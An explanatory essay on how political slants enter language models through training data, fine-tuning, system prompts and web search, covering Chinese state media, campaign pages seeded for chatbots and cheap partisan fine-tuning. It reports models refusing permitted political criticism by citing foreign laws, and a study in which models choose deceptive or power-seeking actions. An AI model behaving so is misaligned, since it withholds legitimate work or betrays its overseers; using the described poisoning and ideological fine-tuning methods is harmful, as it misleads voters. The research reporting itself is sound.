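# Training AI systems to follow a political party line, and the human faults they can pick up with it

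## How language models are trained, and what it means to give one a party line

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on these models, and some people ask them political questions. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Only 9% named chatbots as a source of political information, compared with 54% for television. But about a third of those who used chatbots had used them before the election to look into politics and current affairs.

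A chatbot's answers depend on choices its developer made, or left to chance, while building it. Whoever controls those choices can make the answers favour one side. A party line is a set of positions that a party, government or owner wants repeated regardless of the evidence or the user's question. A partisan model is a language model trained or instructed to take one political side.

### Where politics enters a model

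This section follows one question, whether the state should provide free childcare, through the whole training process. Voting advice sites ask Europeans questions like this to match them with parties. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured models' stances using 239 statements from such sites, including "Childcare being free for all parents for at least three days a week".

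Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The developer gathers a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Nobody gives the model an opinion on childcare at this stage, but the text includes newspaper columns, manifestos and parents' forums. If "free childcare would" continues more often with "help working mothers" than with "burden taxpayers", the model learns those odds. Ceron and colleagues sampled the pretraining text of three openly documented model families and found that about 5.4% of documents took a political side, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

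Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but answers questions unreliably. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant by training it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions paired with good answers. If the examples on family policy set out costs and benefits, the model will tend to do the same; if they all argue for free places, it will too. The examples can lean to one side without anyone planning it. Ceron and colleagues studied OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, and found less politics in the fine-tuning data than in the pretraining text but a greater imbalance, with 6.28 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

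Preference training then rewards the answers that human raters, or a scoring model built to imitate them, prefer. This can turn a small majority among raters into a strong preference in the model. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer in favour of free childcare to an equally well-written one against it. The standard method gives each answer a score and sets the gap between the scores at the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the model's odds of giving the favoured answer by e^(gap/β), where β is a setting that limits how far training may move the model from its starting point, with smaller values allowing more movement. With β at 0.1, a common choice, a model that began evenly split ends up at nearly 58 to 1 in favour. Real training runs do not reach exactly this limit, but the calculation shows why the raters' politics matter even when they are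 only slightly lopsided. Scoring models can also be biased. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared matched pairs of political statements and found that open scoring models gave higher scores to the left-leaning ones.

Researchers disagree about which of these stages matters most. Ceron and colleagues compared the stances of the training text and the model across eight policy areas, and in OLMo 3 the correlation was already above 0.9 in the base model. This suggests that pretraining matters most, but the evidence is limited. There are only eight data points per model, and the pretraining collections are so politically similar that a model matching one would match nearly all of them. Ceron and colleagues also acknowledge that a correlation does not show that changing the text would change the model's answers.

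Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about attitudes to countries. They gave seven base models and their finished chat versions short accounts of disputes between two states, and measured which state each model picked as more justified. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral on China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, later training moved the model in the direction associated with its developer's home country or region, although only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. All the models were small, and Bladon and Bent concede that a base model may hold leanings that a forced choice does not reveal. The two results may well be compatible, since pretraining could supply the associations and later training could determine which of them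 appear in an answer.

The effect of later training seems to depend more on its content than on what the stage is called. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a non-political habit, favouring harmless options, through saved intermediate versions of OLMo models. The chat model showed almost none of this habit until preference training. The same stage did not produce the habit in a related model, whose preference data ranked the quality of reasoning rather than the conduct of an assistant.

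After training, an operator can still steer the model with a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. For example, an operator can write "You speak for the Family Party; defend its childcare plan" in a minute, and can remove the instruction by deleting that sentence.

The last way a party line can enter a chatbot's answers is through web search. Many chatbots look up pages while answering and write their reply from what they find, so an answer on childcare may rest on a ministry's press release or on a hostile newspaper. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the research organisation ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. Of 300 answers, 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a fixed opinion, so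 it depended partly on the user's own slant. However, a chatbot that cites a source does not necessarily repeat its claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a July test in which six chatbots with web access correctly debunked false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time.

### Slant, stance, line and persona

A slant is a measurable lean in a model's answers towards one side, intended or not. A model that supports free childcare in most phrasings of the question, and also supports most other welfare spending, has a slant even if its developer never thought about family policy. Slants can come from training data that isn't about politics. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of a Qwen model were trained only to prefer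 certain American sports teams, coastal teams for one copy and southern teams for the other. Both copies' political answers moved away from the original model's, occasionally to radical positions, and the paper gives no clear reason why.

A party line covers more than a stance on a single issue. A parents' charity might run a chatbot that argues for free childcare and has no view on prisons or NATO. A party's chatbot defends the childcare plan along with the party's tax and policing plans, whatever the reasons for or against them. It keeps defending the childcare plan after a good study finds that the scheme failed, or when the user asks only what it would cost. If the party drops the plan, the chatbot has to drop it too.

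A persona is the character a model speaks as, whether an operator assigns it or the model infers it from its training examples. A partisan persona has a voice as well as positions. It speaks of "us" and "them", and it may have enemies. A model can follow a party line without such a persona, for example by stating the party's positions in a flat, official tone. It can also adopt a partisan persona without promoting any party, as when a novelist asks for dialogue from a furious activist. Much of the worry about partisan models is about whether a developer can train a model to follow the line without also giving it a persona like the activist's.

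### Who wants a model with a line

Political parties have the most obvious motive for giving a model a party line. An assistant that tells voters the party's childcare plan is unaffordable is no use to its campaign, and a chatbot can answer thousands of voters at once in the same words. Governments may want their version of events to prevail, at home and abroad. China's regulations set political requirements for chatbots, and states can also act less directly, through the text that models learn from. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* describes research in *Nature* that found Chinese state-linked material in training data, and found that models gave more favourable answers about China when asked in Chinese than in English. A chatbot's owner may think that competing chatbots lean the wrong way and want a corrective, as Elon Musk did with Grok.

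Some users also prefer a chatbot that takes their side, and a chatbot can start doing so without its owner intending it. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT's memory and custom-instruction features to give it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other subjects. Its answers varied with the politics it had inferred. How strongly people want this is less clear. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found no significant link between users' preferences among AI search answers and the political orientation of the news those answers cited. Users may not look at citations, though, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that people seek out a chatbot that takes their side.

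### Two kinds of polarisation

Ideological polarisation is growing distance between the policy views of opposed groups, while affective polarisation is growing dislike and distrust between them, whatever their policy views. Suppose the supporters of two parties rate free childcare from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly for), and rate each other from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). At the start, their average ratings for childcare are 7 and 4, and each side rates the other 50. Five years later, the childcare averages are 8 and 3, and each side rates the other 60. Ideological polarisation has gone up, because the gap on childcare has grown from three points to five, but affective polarisation has gone down, because the two sides feel warmer towards each other.

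The reverse is also possible. Both parties could adopt the same childcare scheme and their supporters converge on 6, while an ugly election lowers their warmth toward the other side to 20. Political scientists use the term negative partisanship for voters who form their opinions mainly against a party they dislike, and these voters can loathe the other side without disagreeing much over policy. The gap between party averages can also widen without anyone changing their mind on childcare, if supporters of the scheme move to one party and opponents to the other. A study of chatbots that measures only policy views, or only feelings, can therefore miss a change in the other.

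### The concern, in two claims

One claim is that partisan models divide people further. Another is that a model taught to take a side also learns how partisans behave at their worst, including hostility to opponents, biased reasoning, deceit and approval of violence. Either could be true without the other. A party chatbot could be polite and honest and still divide a country further, while a vicious one could have no effect on the public because nobody reads it.

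A chatbot can persuade people without dividing them. If a chatbot that favours free childcare raises support for it by one point among both parties' supporters, the gap between them stays the same. The gap grows when the two sides move in opposite directions, because each side picks its own chatbot or because people react against the other side's. The claim that chatbots divide people would be supported by an experiment that randomly assigned people to partisan or neutral models and found, weeks later, wider policy gaps or colder feelings between the sides. Evidence against it would be that both sides move the same way, that the effects fade within days, or that people do not choose chatbots by their politics.

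The claim about vices needs a different test, using a model trained only on sober statements of position, because a model trained on hateful text can be expected to produce hateful text. The claim gains support if the model becomes hostile or dishonest on other subjects and a copy trained on equally narrow but apolitical material does not. It loses support if the vices appear only where the training text already contained them, or appear just as often in the apolitical copy. Neither of the two early chatbots that people often cite as proof that models absorb the worst of politics meets this test.

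Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It had the persona of a young American woman and was aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay was supposed to get smarter through conversation. Within a day users had it posting racist abuse and praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it down. Microsoft had used filtering and stress tests before the release, but in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) it admitted a "critical oversight" and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Loukides (2016), in *Learning from Tay*, concluded that what people fear in AI is "our own worst selves".

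Tay showed that a chatbot open to the public can be manipulated by whoever organises first, but nobody had taught it a political side, so it is not evidence of what follows from teaching one. Many of its worst posts came from users who told it to repeat their words, which is closer to parroting than to learning, although some of its offensive replies had no such prompt. Microsoft's similar bot XiaoIce had some 40 million users in China, and Santa Clara University, comparing the two, noted that some press coverage called XiaoIce the "nicer" one. That suggests that the surroundings mattered, but the bots differed in platform, language and public all at once.

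GPT-4chan, from June 2022, comes closer. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model, on three and a half years of posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, put the total at 134.5 million posts and described the board as a hub for conspiracy theories, racism and sexism. Kilcher then used bots running the model to post on the same board. They wrote more than a tenth of the board's posts in one day, according to The Next Web, and posted more than 30,000 times before Kilcher stopped them.

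Kilcher also advertised the model as more truthful than GPT-3, based on a benchmark of common misconceptions. The Gradient pointed out that all the models in question scored below chance on the multiple-choice part, so training that merely made the answers more random would have raised the score. GPT-4chan did show that one person with standard tools can train a model to write like the users of a political forum, well enough to puzzle its regulars for a while. But that way of writing was already in the training text. In *GPT-4chan*, the page that accompanied the model, Kilcher, writing as ykilcher, gave its intended use as reproducing text "according to the distribution of its input data". Because the training text contained both the board's opinions and its abuse, nobody could tell from the result whether the opinions alone would have made the model abusive.

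In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on non-abusive questions and answers about economics that leaned left or right but were factually defensible and passed a content filter. The models shifted to the matching side on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, and in the most extreme cases produced endorsements of political violence. Showing the model the same examples in its instructions, without training, shifted it in the same direction, but less than fine-tuning did. The claim about vices predicts this kind of result. How much the result supports the claim depends on how often such endorsements occur, and on whether equally narrow but non-political training would produce them too.

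## Choosing the text: how the words of governments and parties enter a model

A base model learns how often each continuation follows a string of words, so repeating a position in the training text makes the model more likely to state it. Suppose 100 web pages contain the words "the free childcare scheme has been a", and 60 of them continue with "success" and 40 with "failure". A model trained on those pages learns odds of about 3 to 2. Then a ministry writes an article containing the "success" wording, and 200 local newspapers print it with small changes. The count is now 260 to 40, or 6.5 to 1. If the government also makes websites delete 30 of the "failure" pages, the count is 260 to 10, or 26 to 1.

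A chatbot's temperature setting, which affects how it picks words, can exaggerate these odds. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the odds it learned. At 0.5 it squares them, so 6.5 to 1 becomes about 42 to 1, and at 0 it always picks the likelier word. Praise for the scheme can therefore become the default answer even if nobody at the company that built the model has a view on childcare. This arithmetic is only a rough sketch, because real models generalise across many phrasings and later training can change the answer. But it shows why control of the press helps shape a model's answers, because 200 reprints of one article outweigh 40 people who each reached their own conclusion. Developers remove duplicate pages before training, but lightly edited copies are harder to catch.

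### Chinese state media in training text

China is a good place to test this because its central government sends newspapers scripted articles that researchers can trace. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six connected studies of Chinese state-linked training data. They started with two collections of what they call "state-coordinated" media: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had linked to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

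In the first study, researchers searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages. They counted a page as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. Two research assistants checked pairs of pages and articles just above the threshold. One saw signs of copying in 86% of the pairs and the other in 95%. About 3.1 million Chinese-language pages matched, or 1.64% of the total. The share was between 3% and 24% for pages mentioning political leaders or institutions, depending on the keyword, and near the overall rate for pages about football and the weather.

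Waight and colleagues note that 1.64% is 41 times the share of pages that come from Chinese Wikipedia's site. But the 1.64% was measured by looking for copied text, while the Wikipedia share was measured by web address. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12, which is still large.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known Chinese government or news site, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still miss most of the matching pages. One biotech company's website supplied 1,892 matching pages, more than the Urumqi city government's news site did. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Stewart, one of the researchers, said that the same phrasing circulates "until it looks like part of the broader information environment".

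CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data. For the second study, the researchers therefore picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they produced the rest almost exactly. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data. It can't show how many state articles the data included, since official phrases also appear in other people's writing, or whether training on those articles affected the opinions the models express.

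### Does the text change the answers?

The third study tested that directly. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. They then fine-tuned every version in the same way, in English, to answer questions. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change.

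The other two sets also moved the model in the government's favour, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both said it was. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country and referred to "people's democracy". The change also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

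This result shows causation, which the correlations of Ceron and colleagues could not, because the researchers changed the text themselves and saw the answers change as a result. The effect also survived a round of fine-tuning, although that fine-tuning did not target politics. The size of the effect is harder to generalize to commercial models, because the scripted articles came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have the most influence, and the model had almost no other Chinese text to dilute them. Waight and colleagues got similar results with Llama 3.1, but they do not claim to have imitated how companies train their models.

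The fourth study asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated into a single language to hide which prompt each came from. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The researchers then repeated the test on more models with an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge chose the answer to the Chinese prompt in about 69% of comparisons with Claude Sonnet and 88% with the larger Claude Opus. The figures for OpenAI's models were about 73% with GPT-3.5 and 84% with GPT-4o, so the gap was wider for the larger model from each company. Some models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea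 in Chinese, but not about Britain or the United States.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones people had asked, including 822 messages to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. Half of the political requests in a sample of Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations were for text such as school essays and work documents, so a slanted answer can reach other readers under the name of the person who asked for it.

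In both of these studies the language of the question caused the difference in the answers, because the researchers changed nothing else. The studies do not show whether state media caused that difference, since people writing in Chinese without state instruction may also be more favourable to China than people writing in English. The third study suggests that this explains part of the gap, because even ordinary Chinese web pages shifted Llama's answers somewhat in that direction. Nobody outside the companies can say how large a part without access to their data.

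The sixth study compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so the country's own media probably supply much of the text in that language. Across 4,941 prompts about countries with a less free press, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or a slight one in the other direction. This result is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from the others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages. The pattern did not appear when the same questions were about the United States and China instead, so a general tendency to be more flattering in some languages probably does not explain it.

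Together, the six studies make a strong case that state text reaches commercial models and a reasonable one that it affects their answers. They don't show that China set out to influence American chatbots, and Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional. This influence is also weaker than direct control. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the prompts.

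Most of the models in the paper were old by the time it appeared. Messing, another of the researchers, has since rerun the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. All the newer models still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89.

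The newer models also completed more of the state phrases, but the old and new rates are not strictly comparable. According to *Memorization Evidence*, only the newer models were told to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than 64. The scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match. The country comparison changed too. *Cross-National Audit* leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions. These differences would not easily explain a correlation that strong, but they make it hard to tell whether the problem has grown.

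Governments may also influence models through text about their laws. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests in which Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for political criticism of various leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Thailand, and 14% of requests about freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch. Gemini 3 Flash, also from Google, refused nothing. The two models probably learned from similar text. If so, both learned about the laws from that text, and some later choice determined whether each model acted on them.

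### Partisan news and forums

The Chinese case concerns a state with no legal opposition, but an earlier experiment did something similar with the two sides of American politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on news articles and Reddit posts from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources. They then measured each version's stance with the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz. The models generally moved towards the side whose text they were trained on, mostly by small amounts. Text from after Donald Trump took office in January 2017 tended to push them further from the centre than earlier text.

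Feng and colleagues' more important result came from training the versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation. The left-leaning versions were better at recognising hate speech against groups such as Black and gay people, and the right-leaning versions were better when the targets were white people or men. Both were also stricter about misinformation from the other side's media than from their own side's. A model like this would apply a double standard if used for moderation, even if nobody asked it a political question.

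This is an early sign that a model can pick up biased judgement along with political positions. But as with GPT-4chan, the training text contained both the positions and the bias, since partisan writers are also quicker to notice offences against their own people. Ordinary web text also favours "us" over "them" to some extent. The models were tiny by current standards and, unlike today's chatbots, needed separate training for each task. The experiment is still a reason not to judge a training text only by the opinions it contains.

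### What text about AI teaches a model about itself

A party that trains its own model might want it to hold the party's positions without picking up the party's worst habits. One possible way is to add training text that describes how the model should behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such descriptions on conduct rather than politics, by examining whether a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI systems becomes more treacherous.

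The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, and two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of documents an AI behaved badly in a high-stakes situation, and in the other it behaved well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. One of the actions was "misaligned", meaning that the AI deceived people, sought power or otherwise went against its developers' intentions. In a typical example, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own.

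| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the invented documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers wrote the invented documents to cover the situations in the middle column, so a model could do well there by remembering the right answer. The last column is a better test, and there the good examples still cut misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples made no difference. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing discussion of AI, which is convenient for developers because it is hard to find and remove every unwanted document.

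Later training weakened these effects but did not erase them. All four versions went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The rate for the version with good examples had risen slightly during the later training. Tice and colleagues suspect this was because the safety examples at that stage dealt with misuse, such as dangerous requests, and not with an AI's own deceit or pursuit of power. Oddly, the version with bad examples ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a fault may be easier to train away when the model has learned it clearly.

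This suggests that the developer of a party-line model could mix the party's positions with descriptions of an assistant that argues for them honestly and treats opponents decently. The experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, but it tested multiple-choice answers about AI conduct, and choosing the decent option is easier than staying fair through a long argument about immigration.

### Pages written for chatbots to find

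All the text discussed so far entered a model during training. Such text changes the model's internal numbers, takes months to reach the public and is very hard to remove afterwards. Text found through web search affects only the chatbot's current reply, but it can reach that reply within minutes, so search is the obvious route for a campaign with an election in November.

During the 2026 midterms, American campaigns began publishing text to change what chatbots said about their candidates. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic candidate for Missouri's state legislature. When asked whom voters should support in the primary, a chatbot recommended Lloyd's opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd put a question-and-answer page about himself on his campaign website, and the chatbot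 then favoured him. The two answers are weak evidence that the page caused the change, since chatbots can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. But the research company Caucus AI found that new text on Wikipedia could appear in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. States United examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six states and found that Wikipedia was the dominant source for questions about candidates.

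Some consultants want to go much further than one web page. *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, describes a pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. The consultants proposed to publish hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots, buy placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and post on Reddit. They would then track the chatbots' answers and revise the content until the answers matched Minogue's platform. This resembles training in reverse, because the campaign would adjust the text to suit a model it doesn't control. Minogue's campaign did not respond to Reuters, and there is no evidence that it bought the plan.

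Others have built websites that look like independent local newspapers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of such sites in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard collected 168 election answers from seven chatbots and found that 48.2% cited at least one partisan site posing as local news. Only one answer mentioned that a site it cited was partisan. NewsGuard sells labels meant to address this problem, so it has an interest in finding it. An answer can also cite a site without taking its side.

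In one case the answer did seem to follow the site. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR on a network of such sites whose origin is unknown. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, and it put the Democrat Sean McCann first, citing the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories the Beacon had published were about McCann. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. The pages were equally available to both companies, so the difference probably lies in how their search systems select and rank sources.

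Money affects what a chatbot can read, both in training and while answering. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) points out that many large Western news outlets charge readers and block AI companies' software, while state media are free and open. Waight and colleagues make the same point about training data. Partisan sites have a similar advantage. The New York Times reports that the consultancy Dewey Square found far-right sites and those with very low factual standards had made themselves easier for AI tools to read than centre-left or highly factual outlets had.

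This problem existed before chatbots, and they may handle it better than a page of links does. In the July test of foreign propaganda, NPR found that chatbots failed less often than search engines. A search counted as a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. AI answers cited state-controlled media about as often as search results linked to them. But a chatbot removes the list of competing links, which could let a voter in Kalamazoo notice that only one newspaper reports the faults of a candidate's rivals, or that all of that newspaper's stories are about the same man.

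## Fine-tuning a model to take a party's positions

A party that wants a chatbot to take its positions can fine-tune an existing model instead of filling the web with its own text and hoping that a developer collects it. Fine-tuning takes hours and can cost a few hundred dollars. Researchers have done this many times, mostly to find out how easy it is. They collect questions paired with one side's answers, train the model until it tends to give such answers, and test it on questions it wasn't trained on.

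The test matters because a party's chatbot will get questions that nobody wrote an answer for, such as whether the free childcare plan should pay grandparents, and will have to answer them as the party would.

The best-known early attempt was RightWingGPT, which Rozado (2023) described in *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. Rozado had given ChatGPT 15 political quizzes, and its answers scored as left-leaning on 14. To show that this could be reversed cheaply, Rozado fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family on 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer answers on political subjects, and used another model to reword the questions and enlarge the set. The computing cost less than $300, and RightWingGPT gave consistently right-of-centre answers on quizzes kept out of the training.

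Political quizzes cover much the same topics, though, so the next quiz will contain little that is new to a model trained on 354 quiz answers. The training answers also covered a whole political programme, from low taxes and Christian morality to bigger defence budgets. RightWingGPT therefore showed that the procedure was cheap, but not whether a model can infer a party's position on one subject from its positions on another.

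### Choosing the examples

Rozado's examples were written and selected by hand, which limits how many a small team can produce. For a later version, described in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado used 31,848 pieces of text from conservative magazines, books and model-written answers. A matching model, LeftWingGPT, was trained on 34,434 pieces of left-leaning text, including articles from The Atlantic and The New Yorker. Each model moved towards its intended side. A third model, trained largely on a think tank's attempts to reconcile left and right, ended up nearer the centre, so the procedure can also produce a moderate model.

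Essays contain good arguments, but they are not answers to questions. *PoliTune* (2024) addresses this by having a large model read posts from one side, write an instruction that each post could answer, and then write the opposing party's answer to the same instruction. A developer can use such pairs of answers for preference training. Parliamentary speeches are another source. The training format in *ParliaBench* (2025) labels each speech with the party and its political orientation, so an operator could in principle switch the model's side by changing the label.

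A developer can also have a model write both the questions and the answers. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) started from Pew Research Center survey questions and had GPT-4 produce about 6,000 similar ones on six subjects. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. The researchers told it to keep the answers under 100 words and to convey the side's values subtly, without naming the side.

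This gives the developer control over tone, because the examples contain a party's arguments without the insults found in real political posts. But the positions are GPT-4's idea of what conservatives or progressives think, and GPT-4 didn't always write answers with the slant the researchers requested. When they had it classify its own "right-leaning" answers, it labeled 89% of the answers on the economy as right-leaning, but only 43% of those on gender and 35% of those on science. It labeled most of the others neutral.

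To get real opinions, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, collected 250,760 statements by 447 American politicians. GPT-4o rewrote each usable statement as an answer and wrote a matching question. For example, "Abolish the death penalty" became "I believe the death penalty should be abolished", in reply to a neutral question about the speaker's stance. The positions came from politicians, but the rewriting removed most of the original tone.

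### Training the whole model or a small add-on

Fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's billions of internal numbers, but this needs expensive hardware and produces a complete new copy of the model.

Low-rank adaptation uses fewer computing resources. It leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and trains a correction to add to them. The numbers are arranged in grids, and a typical grid in a model with 8 billion parameters is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. The correction to a grid must be the same size, but the method builds it by multiplying two thin grids, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Only these two are trained, and together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original. The 16 is called the rank, and it limits how many independent patterns of change the correction can contain.

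Paschalides and colleagues used this method, with a rank of 16, on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The correction fits in a separate file, so a party could publish one for supporters to attach to a free model. Removing the file restores the original model. With closed models such as GPT-3.5, the customer uploads examples and OpenAI's service does the training.

None of these experiments used the same model and the same partisan examples to compare a small add-on with full training, so it is unclear whether the add-on picks up fewer unwanted habits.

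### A thousand examples, then a hundred

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 pairs at a time, all from one subject and one side. They first removed any training question that touched on the other five subjects. GPT-4 then classified each model's answers, and the score for a subject was the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. A score of −1 means every answer leaned left, and +1 means every answer leaned right. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores before and after right-leaning training.

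| Subject of the test questions | Before training | After training on the same subject | After training on race only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.11 | +0.92 | +0.83 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.78 | +0.94 | +0.84 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.85 | +0.49 | +0.45 |
| Immigration | −0.29 | +0.87 | +0.78 |
| Race | −0.82 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Science | −0.52 | +0.43 | +0.35 |

The scores for training on the same subject are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the test questions were also in the training set. On all six subjects, Llama 2 scored within 0.02 of the training answers themselves, as it would if it had copied them. Copying would also explain why scores rose less for gender and science, where GPT-4 had written milder training answers.

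The last column is a better test. Training GPT-3.5 only on right-leaning answers about race moved it from clearly left to clearly right on the economy. Graham and colleagues later found that training on economics similarly shifted a model's answers on other subjects. Left-leaning training also worked, but it had less room to move GPT-3.5 on subjects where the model already leaned left. On guns, where GPT-3.5 started near the middle, left-leaning training on the subject moved its score from −0.11 to −0.98.

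Llama 2 was less consistent, so a party could not count on fine-tuning such a model on one topic to give it the party's positions on others. Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about race moved its score on the economy from −0.66 to +0.68, but its score on immigration only from −0.02 to +0.09. Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about immigration even moved it slightly to the left on guns, from −0.06 to −0.25.

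Chen and colleagues' test prompt probably exaggerated the scores, because it asked for an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology". The scores therefore show which side a model takes when told to take one. A user who asks what a childcare scheme costs may see a much smaller change. GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and judged the results, so it could have been recognising its own style. The researchers checked for this by giving the models the Political Compass quiz, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. After right-leaning training, GPT-3.5 still moved right by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the training subject, but Llama 2 moved right by only 0.03 to 0.34. Left-leaning training on any subject moved Llama 2 left by more than 0.5.

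The researchers then reduced the number of examples, using Llama 2 and the pairs on gender and sexuality. With 100 left-leaning pairs, the model's scores on the economy and race came close to −1, and its score on immigration fell from about neutral to about −0.7. Using 500 pairs added little. With 100 right-leaning pairs, the model moved well to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration, where it needed more examples. So 100 examples can be enough, but the number needed depends on the subject and the political direction.

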